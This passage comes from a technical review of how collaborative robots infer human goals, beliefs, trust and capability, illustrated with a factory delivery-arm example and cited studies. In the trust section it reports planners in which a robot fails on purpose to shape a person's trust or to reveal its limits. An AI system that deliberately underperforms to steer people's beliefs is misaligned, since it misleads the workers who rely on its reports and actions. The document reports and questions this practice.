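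Another version, maximum entropy inverse optimal control, is closer to the noisily rational model. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use it to predict how people steer a robot. It applies the exponential rule to a whole sequence of actions ξ:

P(ξ | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of ξ for that goal)

There is no separate β here, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. The software therefore cannot determine from behaviour alone whether a person cares a lot about a difference or is just very consistent.

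### A few types of operator

Learning a full set of weights for each new worker could take a long time. Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that people may differ in many details but usually follow only a few overall strategies. Their robot learns these strategies from earlier workers and then estimates which one a new worker follows.

In the main task, a person puts screws into three positions and a robot drills them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot to demonstrate how they would like it to drill. Each gave three demonstrations, 54 in total.

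The software represents each type of person with a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. It begins with random tables and assigns each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table from the demonstrations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. To choose the number of types, it tries every number from two to ten and penalises larger numbers for the added complexity.

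The search found two types of people. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling began, while "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw straight away. When Nikolaidis and colleagues left out each person in turn and classified them using the other 17, the classifications matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The types were easy to separate in this task, and because the search started at two types, it could not have shown that one was enough.

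The software then learns a reward for each type by inverse reinforcement learning, and the robot plans using a POMDP in which the type is hidden. A type stays useful for longer than a goal. The arm may work out within ten seconds whether the worker wants a bracket, but what it learns about their working style on the first cabinet can still help with the tenth.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also simulated workers who increasingly placed screws in a different order from the one they had demonstrated. An earlier method, which learned only from the individual's own demonstrations, did worse as these departures grew, but the method with types did not, because it could also draw on demonstrations from others of the same type. The simulated workers never switched types, though a real worker might when a deadline approaches.

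In a second task, a robot held a large box while a worker refinished its two sides. The types, learned from six people, were "left side first" and "right side first". One worker first moved to the right and then went left. The robot kept still until it was confident enough, then turned the box to present the left side.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Keeping still is safe, but it wastes time if the robot could already do something useful. The shared-autonomy system with the feeding fork, described earlier, helps with several goals at once. Its designers call the planning method hindsight optimisation. For each possible movement a, the software works out the cost of finishing the job under each goal, then averages the results:

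Q(a) = Σ P(goal) × Q_goal(a)

Suppose the delivery arm would be 4 seconds from either part at the middle of the rack, while at the bracket bin it would be 1 second from a bracket and 9 from a panel. If the worker is equally likely to need either part, the arm would be 5 seconds away on average at the bracket bin, so the middle is better. After the worker's first step to the right, the probability that they need a bracket is 0.73. The average for the bracket bin then falls to about 3.2 seconds, and the arm should go there.

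The calculation is fast enough to run 50 times a second. The system never acts just to learn the goal. Javdani and colleagues regard this as an advantage in joystick control, because other studies suggest that people get frustrated when a machine keeps using them as a source of answers.

Shared control makes it harder to infer the goal, because the person and the software both move the arm. If the software predicts that the user wants the cup and moves the arm towards it, a predictor that uses only the arm's position will count that movement as further evidence for the cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only the user's joystick movements. A delivery arm could make a similar mistake by parking in front of the panel bin and then treating the worker's detour to the right as a sign that they want brackets. Counting only the worker's movements would not prevent this mistake,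 so the software would also have to account for the blocked route when it calculates the value of each step.

In the easier grasping task, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. Although the new method saved them time and effort, they tended to prefer predict-then-act, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (new method). With so few people, this could be chance. They also felt more in control with predict-then-act, and one said the new method seemed to have "a mind of its own". Several people who preferred predict-then-act had often pushed against the new method's movements, which suggests that it was reaching for the right object in a way they didn't like.

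For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed the results of 22. They also tested direct control and a fully autonomous robot. Full autonomy was the fastest, but the robot chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimisation, people speared the right bite more often than with direct control or predict-then-act. Eight of the 22 never had to switch the joystick between its control modes. But if the camera got a bite's position slightly wrong, the system stored the goal in the wrong place and kept pulling the fork back there while the user tried to correct it.

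The study closest to parts delivery involved wrapping gifts. The person wrapped one box while the robot had to stamp a different one, so the robot used its estimate of the person's goal to choose a box they were unlikely to need. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot than they did with the older predict-then-act method. Total time did not clearly improve, because predict-then-act could use a faster motion planner once it had predicted the goal with enough confidence.

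### What a stop, or no stop, reveals

The worker's reactions to the arm can also indicate whether it is doing what they want. Pressing the stop button suggests that something is wrong, and letting the arm carry on suggests that it is doing well enough. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) presents a method that learns from both. The operator watches a robot and can take over with a controller at any time.

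The method assumes that a person weighs what they would do against what they expect the robot to do. They have to rely on an expectation because they decide before the robot has acted. For a person who would take action a in situation s,

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

Q is how good an action is, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the result is 0, 0.84 when it is 1 and 0.16 when it is −1. Korkmaz and Bıyık use the noisily rational model for the person's own choice of action.

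Suppose the delivery arm is bringing a panel and the worker can see it. The software considers it equally likely that the worker is happy with the panel or would value a bracket 2 units more. If c is 1, the happy worker presses the button with probability 0.16 and the unhappy one with probability 0.84. If the worker doesn't press it, the probability that the panel is right rises from 0.5 to 0.84. If the button is at the other end of the bench and c is 3, not pressing it raises that probability only to 0.54. A robot that treats every uninterrupted delivery as approval will therefore misjudge a worker who can't easily reach the button.

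MILE trains two neural networks together. One represents what the operator expects the robot to do. The other represents what the operator would do, and the robot then uses it to choose its actions. Training adjusts both networks until together they predict when the operator stepped in, and also adjusts the second to reproduce what the operator did after taking over. A stop button would record when the operator objected, but not what they wanted the robot to do instead.

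In four simulated tasks, MILE did as well as or better than other ways of learning from interventions. But the simulated people decided when to intervene by the same formula that MILE assumes, which probably helped it. In a more informative test, a physical robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with very little room for error. The arm began with a policy that could not complete the task, and a person supervised three attempts in each round of training. After four rounds, or twelve attempts, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods hardly improved.

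Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested whether the formula describes real people. Ten participants aged 20 to 28 supervised the same task and could intervene as often as they liked, and did so about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

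The formula is based only on the present moment, but people also think about timing. An operator may let a small mistake continue because it will be easy to fix later. The method also assumes that operators know roughly what the robot will do. The participants had watched three of the robot's attempts beforehand, but a new operator without that experience might stop a delivery that was going well. The formula also doesn't account for operators who weren't watching.

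### Choosing actions that make the goal clearer

All these methods have trouble when the worker's actions would be the same under every goal. Both kinds of cabinet might begin with the same frame and the same screws, so the arm could watch ten minutes of work and learn nothing about which one the worker is building. In the gift-wrapping study, the planning model assumed that the robot's actions could not affect what the person revealed. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. Their robot tries to create situations in which the person's next action will reveal the goal.

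They call these situations critical decision points. To find them, the software predicts the person's next action under each goal and adds up how much the predictions differ:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), over all pairs of goals i and j

Here H is the history of actions so far, π_i gives the probability of each next action under goal i, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. While the worker is driving screws that both cabinets need, M is zero. When the only remaining choice is to step left or right, one common choice of D gives M = 0.46 for the worker with β = 1 and M = 0.91 with β = 3, because the robot can learn more from a single step by a more consistent worker.

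The robot looks several moves ahead, alternating between its own possible actions and the person's likely replies. It scores each sequence by how much it helps the task and how informative the person's next action would be, then takes the first action in the best one. In a kitchen, this usually means doing jobs that many recipes share, which are useful whichever of those recipes the person is making. If the robot fetches the common ingredients and then waits, the person has to add the kale to either the pan or the bowl, which shows whether they are making stew or salad without the robot having to ask.

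Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation with 30 recipes, from oatmeal to pasta. The person and the robot took turns, and only the person knew the recipe. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither made an unnecessary move. The robot's wrong guesses added steps to this total:

| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
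| Actions expected to give the most information about the goal | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which acts on the goal that currently seems most likely | 11.0 |

The robot that sought the most information often took very specific actions, such as fetching an onion when the recipe was a smoothie. Bayesian Delegation acted on poor early guesses, and its mistakes then made the goal harder to infer. The successful method chose actions that would probably be useful even if its current guess was wrong. The simulated people followed valid recipes without mistakes, which real cooks don't always do.

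On a physical robot, the method needed one extra step for a kale and tomato smoothie, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. For a parfait with nuts and chocolate, it needed three, compared with eight to ten. Each result came from a single demonstration in which one of the researchers played the cook.

The same idea works against somebody who is trying not to be found. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker had to work out which of several routes a hider was following. If the seeker chased the hider directly, the hider kept dodging and the seeker learned nothing about the route. It did better by showing itself briefly, driving the hider towards a critical decision point, and then moving out of sight so that the hider returned to the original plan. In tests with physical robots, with five trials for each of six routes, the seeker caught the hider in 27 timesteps on average with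 this strategy, compared with 51 when it tried to get closer and 66 when it searched at random. A researcher steered the hider along a prescribed route here too, so the trials did not test how people would behave if they noticed what the seeker was doing.

The method needs a list of possible goals and realistic ways of pursuing each one. It also assumes that the person never changes goals partway through. In the cooking task, the two partners must take strict turns, and neither may wait. But an assembly worker might pause to answer a colleague, or decide to build the other cabinet first, just when the robot arm has arranged for their next move to be informative.

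## What does the operator know, and what does the operator expect of the robot?

A worker who hasn't heard that the bracket bin has moved will mislead a robot that infers only goals. The arm's software can allow for this by estimating the worker's goal and belief together, with the same rule as before:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

Suppose the panel bin is one step to the left and the old bracket position is several steps beyond it. With β = 1, the worker steps in the direction they think is correct with probability 0.73. The arm starts with even odds on which part the worker wants and on whether the worker knows about the move. The worker then takes three steps left, the last two going past the panel bin.

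| The worker wants | Knows about the move? | At the start | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | Yes | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Bracket | No | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Panel | Yes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Panel | No | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Software that assumed the worker knew about the move would still assign the panel a probability of 0.73 after the third step, although the worker has just walked past the panels. The arm would detect the mistake sooner if it started with a better estimate than even odds, which requires keeping track of what the worker has seen.

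### Two maps of the same room

The household robot that Kolb and colleagues built keeps two maps, one of its own beliefs and one of what the person has probably seen. Each map lists objects with their types and positions, and the two are identical at first. The software updates the robot's own map whenever the camera detects an object in a new place.

To update the second map, the software finds the person in the camera image and uses their hips and shoulders to work out which way their body is facing, because head direction is unreliable at the far side of a room. It selects the objects that would fall within the person's field of view, then draws a line from the person to each one and drops any that are behind a wall. If the person has been out of sight, the software estimates their route with a standard path-finding method and adds the objects they would have seen along it to the map.

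The second map takes its positions from the first, so it can't include anything the robot hasn't detected. If the worker watched the night shift move the bracket bin while the arm was charging elsewhere, the arm couldn't detect that the worker had more up-to-date information.

Kolb and colleagues tested the method in a simulated house. A simulated person left the house tidy, came back to find most of the objects in new places, and walked through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. On average, the robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by 0.356 metres. The simulator's inaccuracies accounted for more than a third of this error. The error barely changed when the robot had perfect information about objects, body positions and routes (0.360 metres), or when the guessed route was left out (0.345 metres). Guessing the route may have been unnecessary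 because the robot was following the person. It could matter more for a delivery arm that spends half its time at the rack.

An error of this size hardly matters for a bin that has moved from one end of the rack to the other, but it could easily lead to a mix-up between two small bins that stand side by side.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes people notice everything in view. The simulated person always did, so the test could not show how well the method works when people miss things. A worker carrying a panel may look straight at the new bracket bin without noticing it. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" or "not seen" with a probability that depends on the viewing angle and how long the object was visible.

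That probability could change what the arm does. Suppose reading a notice takes the worker 2 seconds and walking to the wrong end of the rack wastes 15. If the worker needs a bracket next, the arm should show the notice whenever the probability that they don't know about the move exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13. Now suppose the worker has glanced at the new bin, but such a glance registers only 60% of the time. The probability is then 0.4, and the notice saves 4 seconds on average. Software that assumes perfect attention would set the probability to zero and show nothing. Nobody yet has the data to set that 60% properly. According to Kolb and colleagues, no dataset records what people in a realistic home or workplace know about their surroundings.

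### Which false beliefs are worth correcting?

Somebody who returns to a rearranged house is wrong about where dozens of objects are, but most of these mistakes don't matter. Kolb and colleagues' software first listed the objects that were far from where the person would expect to find an object of that type. It then used a language model to pick the ones relevant to what the person was about to do, such as washing the dishes. The researchers had themselves listed the object types that mattered for each of nine activities, and they compared several methods on 207 decisions.

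| Method | Mentioned objects that were relevant | Relevant objects that it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, whole list at once | 56% | 86% |
| Language model, one object at a time, with written reasoning | 77% | 41% |
| Language model, one object at a time, yes or no only | 76% | 33% |
| Smaller text classifier | 46% | 72% |
| Random choice | 8% | 50% |

Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to mind a missing suggestion less than a wrong one. This seems reasonable for a misplaced sponge. They also propose a future use, warning a worker about a pallet in the aisle, and the method would be a poor choice for that because it leaves out more than half of the relevant objects.

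On an assembly line, a shared plan can provide a firmer test of relevance. Devin and Alami's 2016 robot tracks what its partner knows about the objects and the progress of the plan, and speaks up only when a gap in that knowledge would disrupt the plan. If the arm fetched the hinges while the worker was on the phone, it can stay silent when they are in plain view on the bench, but it should say something if it put them in a drawer and the next step is to fit them.

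Such a robot corrects a false belief only after it has formed. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner by Favier and colleagues that detects false beliefs and helps proactively when cooking pasta with a person. A planner that looks ahead could also prevent some false beliefs. For instance, the arm could wait to tighten a hidden screw until the worker is there to see it, because a worker who comes back later cannot tell by looking whether the screw is tight.

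Some evidence suggests that correcting people's beliefs helps them with the task itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a sushi-making study by Buehler and colleagues in which a robot told people when they were mistaken about an ingredient, and people recovered from their mistakes much sooner than without the information. However, a person was secretly controlling the robot, so the study doesn't show that a robot can make good corrections on its own.

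### What the operator's reply reveals

A worker may not hear a correction, or may hear it and not believe it. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a model that estimates a person's beliefs and wishes together while a robot tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. They call the model hierarchical because it splits the job into collecting and delivering each toy, which keeps the calculation manageable.

In one demonstration, the user asks for the ball, but the robot finds the teddy bear in its place and reports that somebody has swapped them. If the user then sends the robot to the other location, the model infers that the user now believes the report. If the user ignores the report and tells the robot to pick up what is in front of it, the model infers that the user will still expect a ball until they see the robot holding the bear. A delivery arm could reason similarly about a worker who keeps walking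 left after a notice appears.

In an online study, 110 people each worked with one of four versions of the simulated robot. They first saw where the toys were. Fog then hid the room, and the toys changed places. One version took account of both the person's beliefs and wishes, one of beliefs alone, one of wishes alone, and one of neither. People found the two versions that considered beliefs more transparent, meaning easier to understand and predict, than the two that did not. Considering wishes as well brought no significant improvement. Trust differed significantly only between the version that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither.

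The study is weaker evidence for modelling beliefs than it may seem, because only the two belief-tracking versions told people about the swap. A robot that announced every change without modelling the person might have received the same ratings.

### Mistaken ideas of how the machine moves

An operator who steers the arm by joystick can know where everything is and still give bad commands. Suppose the arm coasts for 10 centimetres after the operator releases the stick, but the operator expects it to stop at once. The arm will overshoot every time. A robot using a noisily rational model would attribute the overshoot to carelessness and lower β, or infer that the operator wanted to reach a point beyond the bin.

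Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, offer a better explanation. They assume that people choose sensible actions for the machine they think they are controlling. The software keeps the noisily rational formula, but calculates the value of each action from what the person believes the action will do rather than what it does. It then searches for the beliefs about the machine that make the person's recorded actions most probable.

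The search needs recordings of tasks with known goals. Otherwise, the software has trouble distinguishing somebody who misunderstands the controls from somebody who wants to go somewhere else. In a simulation, a method that tried to learn the operator's goal and their understanding of the controls at the same time did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. One known task isn't enough, because recordings of a single task would also fit the absurd belief that every push of the stick leads to the goal.

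In another simulation, the user acted as if the controls set an object's speed, when they set its acceleration. The user kept overshooting the target, much like the operator of the coasting arm, and the software correctly identified the mistake.

Once the software has estimated the operator's beliefs, it can translate commands. It calculates where the operator expects the machine to be a moment later, then chooses the real action that comes closest to taking it there. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The participants played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The software found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game.

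With the translation, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance. The translation also made the lander about 30% slower on average, and a slower lander may be easier to control whatever the player believes.

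The software used recordings from earlier players to help each new one, so the study mostly concerned a mistake people shared, and it assumed that the mistake stayed the same. Operators who use an arm every day will probably get used to the coasting, and software that kept correcting for it would then make them stop short.

### What the operator expects the robot to do

The worker also has beliefs about the arm's next move. Somebody who expects it to stay at the rack may walk close behind it instead of keeping well away in case it swings round. A second-order model estimates such expectations. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) point out that the robot could ask people what they expect, but this is intrusive. It could also start from an assumed expectation and update it with what the person has seen the robot do, but the starting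 assumption may be wrong. Brooks and Szafir therefore try to infer the expectation from how the person moves.

The arm and the worker each choose a path by predicting the other's, which again creates a regress of nested beliefs. Brooks and Szafir end the regress by assuming that the person sees the robot as one of a few simple types, each of which moves by a fixed rule and has no model of the person. The software calculates how a person with each view would walk, then uses Bayes' rule to find the view that best explains the person's steps.

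In one study, 102 people moved a marker across a grid past a virtual robot. Before each set of rounds, they learned whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them, and had to answer a question about this correctly. The model was tuned on data from ten of them. For the other 92, it correctly identified which of the four behaviours the person expected 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

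Most of its errors were confusions between the two types that are safe to pass closely (standing still and heading for a fixed place) or between the two that are not. This may be good enough for a delivery arm, which mainly has to estimate whether the worker considers it safe to walk past. The estimate did not clearly help the software predict which goal the person was heading for. Because all the participants had the correct view of the robot, the study did not test whether the method can detect a wrong one.

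### Will the operator go along with the robot?

People's expectations and habits change as they watch a robot work. Suppose the worker likes to receive parts on the left of the bench, but the arm's camera has a clearer view of the right. The arm could always use the left, or it could try the right and see whether the worker accepts the change. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) developed the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model for this kind of choice.

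The model assumes that people consider only the last k steps of the interaction and don't reason about what the robot is thinking, which is another way to cut off the regress. If the robot's recent actions follow a different way of doing the task from the person's own, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α, and otherwise carries on as before. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α the person's adaptability. The robot doesn't know α at first, so it treats α as a hidden quantity, much like a goal in a POMDP.

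For example, the arm could start by treating α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 0.5. If the worker insists on the left after the arm has offered the right, the arm lowers the probability of each value in proportion to how strongly it predicted a switch, and the average falls to 0.25. If the worker insists again, it falls to 0.17. At some point, the drawbacks of persisting outweigh the benefit of the better view, and the arm should give in.

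The researchers tested the model online with 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot called HERB to carry a table through a door. HERB could see the door better if it faced it, but everyone had first chosen to have it face away. With the adaptation model, 57% of people switched to having HERB face the door, compared with 26% with cross-training, an established method in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. A third version of HERB never adapted to the person, which forced everyone to switch, and people rated it as less trustworthy than the version with the adaptation model.

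In a pilot study with a memory length of k = 1, the person and the robot kept switching at the same moment in 23% of cases. When the person went back to their original choice, it matched what the robot had just done, so the robot wrongly concluded that they were adapting. The main study used k = 3, which avoids that mistake.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also expected that people who had refused to adapt would come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and would then become more willing to adapt, but a study with 43 people did not support this. In another study, with 58 people, those who did not adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met the robot in a corridor. A worker's flexibility in one job may therefore help predict how they will behave in another.

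*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the same model to joystick control. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in that setting, a robot that always ignored the user got the best task results but lost the user's trust. It was bound to do well at the task because the researchers had decided in advance which goal was better. An arm that is wrong about the better side of the bench would waste time as well as lose the user's trust.

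### Learning the robot's limits

People often adapt without copying the robot, by working around what it can't do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this with a robot that helped clear a table. The robot couldn't see one of the bins, so it might knock another one off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther of two bottles while it was full of water. The person knew neither of these things. This is how many objects the team would clear:

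| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person has no reason to do more than clear the cups. In the model, a person who sees a robot action go wrong learns the best response to that action with probability 0.9, but learns nothing about the other actions. Over three rounds, trying for both bottles every time should clear about 7.6 objects (0, then 3.6, then nearly 4), compared with about 6.8 for picking up only the nearer bottle and 6 for doing nothing. The robot does best by failing in the first round, because the failure shows the person what the robot can't do.

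Sixty people did the task with a real robot. The team's total was 42% to 52% higher than when the robot used a model that assumed people would learn all of its limits from any one failure. With that model, the robot began with the nearer bottle, and most people then did not know that the farther one would be a problem. People learned a little more slowly than the researchers had assumed. In the second round, 73% emptied the bottle, and by the third, everyone did.

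A deliberate failure makes sense when the robot has no other way to communicate. An arm with a screen could display the weight it can lift, though the worker might need to see the arm struggle with a heavy panel before taking the message seriously.

### Trust as a hidden quantity

Trust is a more general expectation that the robot will do its job well. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the robot plans with a POMDP that treats the person's trust as a hidden variable. It infers trust from the person's behaviour and predicts how each of its actions will affect trust later. How far the robot should rely on the operator is a separate question that requires evidence about the operator's performance.

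In their studies, the robot moved low-risk objects first to build trust. Suppose the delivery arm has to bring a glass door and a box of screws. A worker who is new to the arm would stop it 60% of the time when it picked up the door, but only 20% of the time after watching it deliver the screws safely. If each stop takes 30 seconds, bringing the door first loses 18 seconds on average, and bringing it second loses 6. A planner that ignored trust would rate the two orders equally.

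Chen and colleagues also found that the robot sometimes failed on purpose in order to influence the person's trust. A deliberate failure can be useful when people trust a robot too much, because they may not step in when it is about to make a serious mistake. In a factory, however, failing on purpose could damage parts. It would also mislead the worker about how reliable the arm is, unless the arm was likely to fail at that task anyway.

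*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models a supervisor who can take over at any time, much like a worker with a stop button. The model describes how the supervisor's trust changes after the robot succeeds or fails in handling an incident, and how that trust affects the decision to take over. With a model like this, the arm can consider a second explanation when the worker presses the button. The worker may want the glass door but not trust the arm to carry it, in which case fetching a different part would be the wrong response.

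### Who goes first?

Trust develops over many deliveries, but when the worker and the arm meet in a narrow aisle, each has to predict the other within a second or two. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) models how people's expectations in such encounters change with repetition. It avoids the regress of predictions about predictions by treating the encounter as a game that the person solves in their head. Each player wants to reach a destination with little effort and without coming too close to the other or to an obstacle. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

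The solution contains both the path the person will probably take and the path they expect the robot to take. The solution depends on each player's top speed and preferred distance. For the robot, the software uses the values the person believes it has, which may differ from the real ones. After each step, the software compares both predicted paths with what happened and adjusts the values with an unscented Kalman filter, a method for tracking changing quantities from noisy measurements.

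The robot's actual path is one of these measurements, so the estimate of what the person expects moves towards what the robot does, whether or not the person was paying attention. If a worker walks down the aisle looking at a phone, the arm could overestimate how well the worker can predict its path.

In simulations, the person became faster and more confident over several rounds, and only AToM's predictions improved as this happened. In a doorway, a robot using an older method, the social force model, collided with the simulated person in 7 of 15 rounds. A robot using AToM waited when the person was going to go first. But the comparison favoured AToM, because the simulated people varied mainly in their speed and the distance they kept, which are the quantities AToM tracks.

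Liao and colleagues then asked ten people to walk through a real doorway 20 times as a robot came through the other way. There were no collisions. One person always went first after the fifth round, while another went first for a while and later began to give way. The robot got through faster while a person was behaving consistently. The researchers did not test another prediction method with people, so it is unclear how much of this was due to modelling people's expectations.

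The delivery arm benefits from consulting a second-order model only when different expectations call for different actions. While the arm is alone at the rack, it should fetch the bracket in the same way whatever the worker expects, but how it should approach the bench can depend on those expectations. Suppose a slow approach takes 4 seconds longer and an unnecessary press of the stop button causes a 20-second delay. The arm should slow down if the probability that its normal approach will alarm the worker into pressing the button is above 0.2. Slowing down saves an average of 6 seconds with a recruit who would press the button half the time, but loses an average of 3 with a veteran who would press it one time in twenty. The arm must always keep the required stopping distance, even from a worker who fully expects it to stop in time.

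## What do performance records reveal about skill, workload and reliability?

The arm may need to treat a new worker differently from an experienced one, so it needs a way to estimate skill. The movements it uses to infer goals are of limited help, because a step to the left is mainly evidence of what the worker wants. Performance records collect evidence of ability, such as successes (a cabinet door that closes properly, for example), completion times, errors, and how often somebody had to correct the work. They build up over days rather than seconds and remain useful after the goal has changed. If a worker drops a hinge, the goal-inference software should probably ignore the drop, but the capability model should count it.

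### Counting successes and failures

A simple capability model estimates the probability that a worker will succeed at a task. Such models commonly represent this estimate as a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of successes and failures. The estimated probability of success is a / (a + b).

Suppose a worker's training records give the arm a starting estimate of Beta(8, 2) for hanging doors, or 0.8. On the line, the worker then hangs four doors correctly out of ten. The arm adds the four successes to the first number and the six failures to the second:

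Beta(8 + 4, 2 + 6) = Beta(12, 8)

The estimate falls to 12/20, or 0.6, which could change what the arm does. Suppose the arm can hold a door in place, which takes 10 seconds and always prevents a failure, while a failed attempt wastes 40 seconds. Holding the door saves time on average if the probability of success is below 0.75. The arm would not have helped the worker after training, but would now hold every door.

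By choosing larger or smaller starting numbers, the deployer also decides how quickly the worker's own results can change the arm's estimate. If the arm had started with Beta(80, 20), the same ten jobs would have lowered its estimate only to 0.76, and it would still have left the worker alone.

### Why the estimate may mislead

The ten jobs may have been harder than the training. Suppose the worker trained on small wooden doors, but eight of the ten doors on the line were heavy glass ones. The worker hung both wooden doors and two of the glass ones correctly. If the arm counts the two types separately, its estimate for wooden doors rises to Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.83. For glass doors, it could start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, and reach Beta(3, 7), or 0.3. The overall figure of 0.6 is wrong for both types. Separate counts avoid this error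 but leave fewer results in each category.

The arm's help also affects the worker's score. If the arm holds a door and the worker succeeds, the success is partly due to the arm. In the user study in *Assistron* (2026), people moved objects with a robot using speech and a joystick. Those who did worse with the joystick alone saved more time when the software assisted them (a correlation of 0.76). Some of this may be chance, since a person whose unaided attempt was unusually slow would probably have improved anyway. But if help benefits weaker operators most, assisted scores will make people look more alike than they are, so the arm should at least record when it helped.

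The order of the results also matters. A worker who fails six times and then succeeds four times is probably learning, while one who succeeds four times and then fails six times may be tired. Both records give Beta(12, 8). One remedy is to give older results less weight, for example by multiplying both numbers by 0.8 before adding each new result. The estimate is then 0.69 for the first worker and 0.29 for the second. These estimates still don't show whether the second worker was tired or had harder doors in the afternoon.

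In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act*, Dash, Kaura and colleagues (2026) simulated a household robot that learns how often a person's actions succeed. The robot can then carry a fragile item itself or put a mop nearby in case the person drops it. It completed 85% of its tasks, compared with 57% for a planner without the model of the person. It prevented only slightly more failures (about 19 in 30 trials, compared with 18), but it recovered from most of the failures it didn't prevent, which the other planner hardly ever did.

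A robot that always carries the glass never finds out whether the person has become steadier. If the arm takes over all the glass doors, its estimate of the worker's success with them will stay at 0.3, even if the worker has since learned to hang them. If the arm kept a single count for all doors, nine successes with ten wooden doors would raise the estimate to Beta(21, 9), or 0.7, without any new evidence about glass. Preparing for a failure, as with the mop, lets the person keep trying, which keeps the record up to date. The arm could also leave the worker an occasional glass door when there is time to redo it.

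### Unable, or just unwilling?

A worker who never touches the glass doors may be unable to lift them, or may leave them to the robot arm because it is closer to the rack. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to distinguish between these explanations by looking at how the partners share a whole job. Their software represents a person as a list of things they can or can't do. After each job, it samples 500 possible lists and plans how the team would have worked under each. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened, and concludes that the person can do something if they can do it in most of those lists.

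In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the software got nearly all of them right within five jobs. This was easier because the simulated partner planned its work the way the software assumed. Fifteen people then played a total of 225 rounds of a cooking game whose rules barred them from certain actions. They cooked in many different ways, so the software often found no plan that resembled theirs, and it got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. A version that considered up to 50 plans for each list got 27% to 39% wrong.

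The improved version is clearly better but still performs poorly. When the restrictions removed three of the ten abilities, as two of the three sets did, it was wrong about 29% and 27% of the abilities. That is only slightly better than assuming that the person could do everything, which would have been wrong about 30%.

A good list of someone's abilities may not predict what they will do. With simulated partners in the same game, the software learned to assign fewer jobs that its partners couldn't do. But two of the three types of partner still had to correct its plans about as often as before, because there were several equally good ways to share the work.

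### Inferring intent and capability together

A robot that misjudges what a worker can do may also misjudge what they want. Suppose the arm assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next cabinet needing a glass door. A worker who needs the door will leave it on the rack 10% of the time if they can lift it and 90% of the time if they can't, while a worker who doesn't need it will always leave it. If the arm assumes the worker can lift the door and then sees them walk past it, the probability that they need it falls to 0.09. If the arm instead starts with even odds on whether they can lift it, that probability falls only to 0.33, and the probability that they can't lift it rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

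Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a planner that makes both inferences. They call it TICC, which stands for trust, intent and capability calibration. It is a POMDP that treats three things as hidden: what the person wants, how likely each of their actions is to succeed, and what they believe about the robot's abilities. It separates a person's capability from the workings of the world:

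P(next situation | action) = Σ P(next situation | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

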